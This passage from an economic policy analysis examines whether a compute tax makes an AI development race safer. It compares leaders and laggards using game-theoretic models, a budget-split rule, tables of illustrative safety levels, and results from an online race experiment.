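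If only the winner can cause a disaster, helping the leader is better than helping the laggard whenever θ is above −1. This includes every case in which better performance makes safety harder. But at the highest values of θ in the illustration, helping neither is best, because cheaper compute raises performance too much.

These comparisons suggest how the tax's effects on compute and on the leader's margin combine. In the benchmark contest, both developers lose a fifth of their compute and their relative positions don't change, so only how θ compares with α/β matters. If the tax also widens the leader's margin, both effects are favourable when θ is high. At θ = 0, less compute makes both developers less safe, while a wider margin probably reduces risk if only the winner can cause a disaster and increases it if either developer can.

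Total risk also depends on which developer is more worried about safety. Subsidising a careful developer can lead its rival to lower its safety standards to keep up. If the rival gets the subsidy instead, the careful developer may not lower its standards much. A tax that falls hardest on a careful laggard is therefore not necessarily worse than one that falls hardest on a reckless laggard. The clearest exception is when only the winner can cause a disaster and one developer thinks safety is far harder to achieve than the other does. It is then better to help that developer.

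### A laggard on a fixed budget

The model has no budget limits, so each developer can buy more compute for performance without giving up any safety, as long as the extra compute is worth its price. A cash-constrained laggard can't do this, so the results on subsidies only approximate the tax's effect on such a developer.

A simple way to add the budget limit is to fix each developer's total compute and let it choose only the split. If a disaster costs developers only the prize, each one's best split is then

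X_p / X_s = (β/α) × [(1 − q) × (1 + odds of safety) − θ]

where q is its own chance of winning. A laggard that falls further behind has a lower q, which pushes it towards performance. But if the lost compute also makes its system less safe, the lower odds push it back towards safety.

The table applies this rule to the running example, with α = β = 0.5 and B = 1. A is 2 where θ = 0 and 4 where θ = 2, so that the leader's safety starts slightly above 0.8. The compute totals come from the earlier examples, and only the split is new.

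| θ | Leader's and laggard's compute | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Total safety if only the winner can cause disaster | Total safety if either can |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 and 4 (no tax) | 0.824 | 0.693 | 0.780 | 0.571 |
| 0 | 12.8 and 3.2 (benchmark) | 0.811 | 0.673 | 0.764 | 0.546 |
| 0 | 16 and 3.2 (leader keeps cluster) | 0.827 | 0.671 | 0.778 | 0.555 |
| 2 | 16 and 4 (no tax) | 0.815 | 0.785 | 0.803 | 0.640 |
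| 2 | 12.8 and 3.2 (benchmark) | 0.818 | 0.791 | 0.807 | 0.647 |
| 2 | 16 and 3.2 (leader keeps cluster) | 0.820 | 0.788 | 0.807 | 0.646 |

At θ = 0, the laggard's safety falls by about 2 percentage points, almost entirely because it has less compute. It has 3.2 units whether or not the leader cuts back, and its safety barely differs between the two cases (0.673 and 0.671). It puts about 32 per cent of its compute into safety both before and after the tax, so it doesn't use its compute more recklessly. At θ = 2, the laggard's safety rises slightly because its system is less capable.

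These changes are much smaller than the 10 percentage points in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where a small change in the lead can decide the race, whereas here it only slightly changes the chance of winning. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, vary how decisive a small lead is and find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. The laggard's position would probably matter more in a decisive race than it does in the table.

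The model has other limits. Jensen and colleagues' results come from numerical tests, not proofs. Developers choose only once, compute is their only input, and nobody can enter or leave the race. They also know everything about each other's abilities. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that races are usually safer this way than when each side knows only its own ability, except when the race is very decisive.

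*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies something closer to a budget limit. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Taking resources away from every firm always delays AGI, but it makes AGI more likely to end in catastrophe when few firms are racing and less likely when many are.

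The dividing line is the number of firms at which achieving AGI stops being worthwhile for them on average. Above that number, firms still race because a rival's catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda says the answer "isn't always to tax or restrict resources", and that governments could limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. A compute tax might limit the number of competitors if it forced a laggard out, but it would also take resources from the remaining firms.

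### When a laggard gambles

Instead of gradually changing the split, a laggard could risk everything on an unsafe system or stop trying. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper about rival states, examines when a laggard does each. In its model, both sides gradually learn more about a dangerous technology. In each period, they can deploy it or wait until they understand it better. The most powerful version available is the most likely to win the race, but also the most likely to cause a disaster that harms both sides.

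Winning is worth 0, losing costs e (enmity, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model), and a disaster costs 1. Suppose a laggard will certainly lose unless it deploys now. Deploying wins the race with probability w and causes a disaster with probability δ. If it wins, the laggard avoids a loss of e. If it causes a disaster, it is worse off by 1 − e than if it had simply lost. It should therefore gamble if

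e × w > (1 − e) × δ

With e = 0.5, the laggard deploys whenever it is more likely to win than to cause a disaster. A laggard with a 20 per cent chance of winning and a 10 per cent chance of disaster would deploy. If a tax weakened its system, cutting its chance of winning to 8 per cent but leaving the chance of disaster at 10 per cent, it would hold back.

In the full model, a laggard that waits may catch up. Stafford and colleagues find that a race with a clear leader is more dangerous than a level one if enmity is high and the laggard's weaker technology has a good enough chance of success. Otherwise, the laggard usually waits unless it catches up, and a level race is at least as dangerous. They compare the laggard to a runner near the end of a race, who gives up if far behind but may be tempted to cheat if only somewhat behind.

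A tax could therefore make a laggard more or less likely to gamble. It might turn a level rival into a frustrated laggard that gambles, or push a laggard that was about to gamble so far back that it gives up. Stafford and colleagues similarly argue that when a laggard is ready to gamble, other countries might make the world safer by helping the laggard catch up or by helping the leader get further ahead.

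A laggard's gamble can also make the leader less careful. If a disaster caused by the laggard would harm both sides, the leader may deploy early to end the race before that happens. A wider lead would then make both sides less careful, even if the leader had time for more precautions.

Being short of cash could make a laggard more willing to gamble. A start-up that would go bankrupt if it lost might regard losing as nearly as bad as a disaster, so its e would be close to 1. A laggard with a rich parent company could survive losing, so it has less reason to take the risk. But a cash-constrained laggard may also need new investors before it can deploy anything, and they might refuse to fund a gamble.

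### What participants did when they fell behind

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* analyses 2,888 decisions by 338 of the 471 people recruited online, in 172 pairs. Each participant played the head of a company, which moved forward 1 step after a safe choice and 1.5 steps after an unsafe one. Unsafe choices also paid more in each round.

The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20 per cent chance of ending each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2. But a winner who had chosen unsafe development could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this rose with the share of unsafe choices, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

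After the first round, participants chose unsafe development 64 per cent of the time in the group with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time in each of the other groups. The researchers had predicted that people would choose it less often at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60, and that those who liked risk more would behave differently, but neither prediction held.

The result about falling behind comes from a later, exploratory analysis, and it is weaker than the title suggests. If both participants had just chosen safe development, being one step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about 34 per cent, enough to raise a 50 per cent chance to 57 per cent. This result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out participants' first-round choices. If the participant had just chosen unsafe development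 and the opponent had not, being further behind was estimated to lower the odds of an unsafe choice. In a simpler analysis, participants who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose unsafe development, perhaps because unsafe choices had put them ahead.

The opponent's behaviour had a clearer effect. After choosing safely themselves, participants had about 83 per cent higher odds of choosing unsafe development if their opponent had just chosen it (p = 0.002). This would raise a 50 per cent chance to about 65 per cent. If developers behave similarly, a tax that made the laggard reckless could also make the leader less careful.

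The experiment doesn't test whether distant laggards give up, since nobody could leave the race and each round could widen the gap by only half a step. A laggard also risked unusually little by gambling, because a participant who chose unsafe development and still lost faced no setback. In the researchers' model of the 90 per cent group, a player can do best by staying half a step behind a reckless opponent and letting the opponent take the risk. A real developer couldn't protect itself this way from a disaster that harmed everyone.

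Both participants also had the same options throughout, so any participant who fell behind did so because of their choices, not because of having less money. A cash-constrained laggard might react differently to a gap that it couldn't close by taking more risks.

### Who can cause the disaster?

Suppose the tax widens the leader's margin, which makes the leader more careful and the laggard less careful. The leader's safety rises from 0.80 to 0.84, while the laggard's falls from 0.70 to 0.60. These safety figures are illustrative and don't come from any of the models. The leader's chance of winning rises from 4/5 to 5/6, as it does in the running example when the leader keeps its cluster.

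If only the winner can cause a disaster, total safety is the average of the two developers' safety, weighted by their chances of winning:

before: 4/5 × 0.80 + 1/5 × 0.70 = 0.78

after: 5/6 × 0.84 + 1/6 × 0.60 = 0.80

If each developer can independently cause a disaster, both have to avoid one:

before: 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56

after: 0.84 × 0.60 = 0.504

The same changes in behaviour therefore make the world slightly safer in the first case and clearly more dangerous in the second. In the second case, the laggard's chance of winning doesn't matter, and a laggard safety level below about 0.67 would cancel the leader's improvement.

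Reality may lie between the two, with a losing developer less dangerous than a winning one but not harmless. Suppose the loser keeps a fraction f of its usual chance of causing a disaster, perhaps because it stops some of its work after losing. Total safety is then 0.78 − 0.22f before the tax and 0.80 − 0.296f after it, so the tax reduces total safety if f is more than about 0.26.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that a race becomes more dangerous the more the eventual loser affects safety, compared with the winner. Safety is then partly a public good, so each side has an incentive to leave it to the other to provide. In the example, the developers might therefore choose lower safety levels from the start if the loser could still do harm.

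The winner-only assumption makes most sense if the danger comes from the first very powerful system, and if the winner can then stop others from building their own or protect the world from them. If the winner can't do either, a laggard a year behind could still build an equally dangerous system. If the tax instead drove the laggard out of the race and the leader's safety were still 0.84, total safety would be 0.84 under either assumption.
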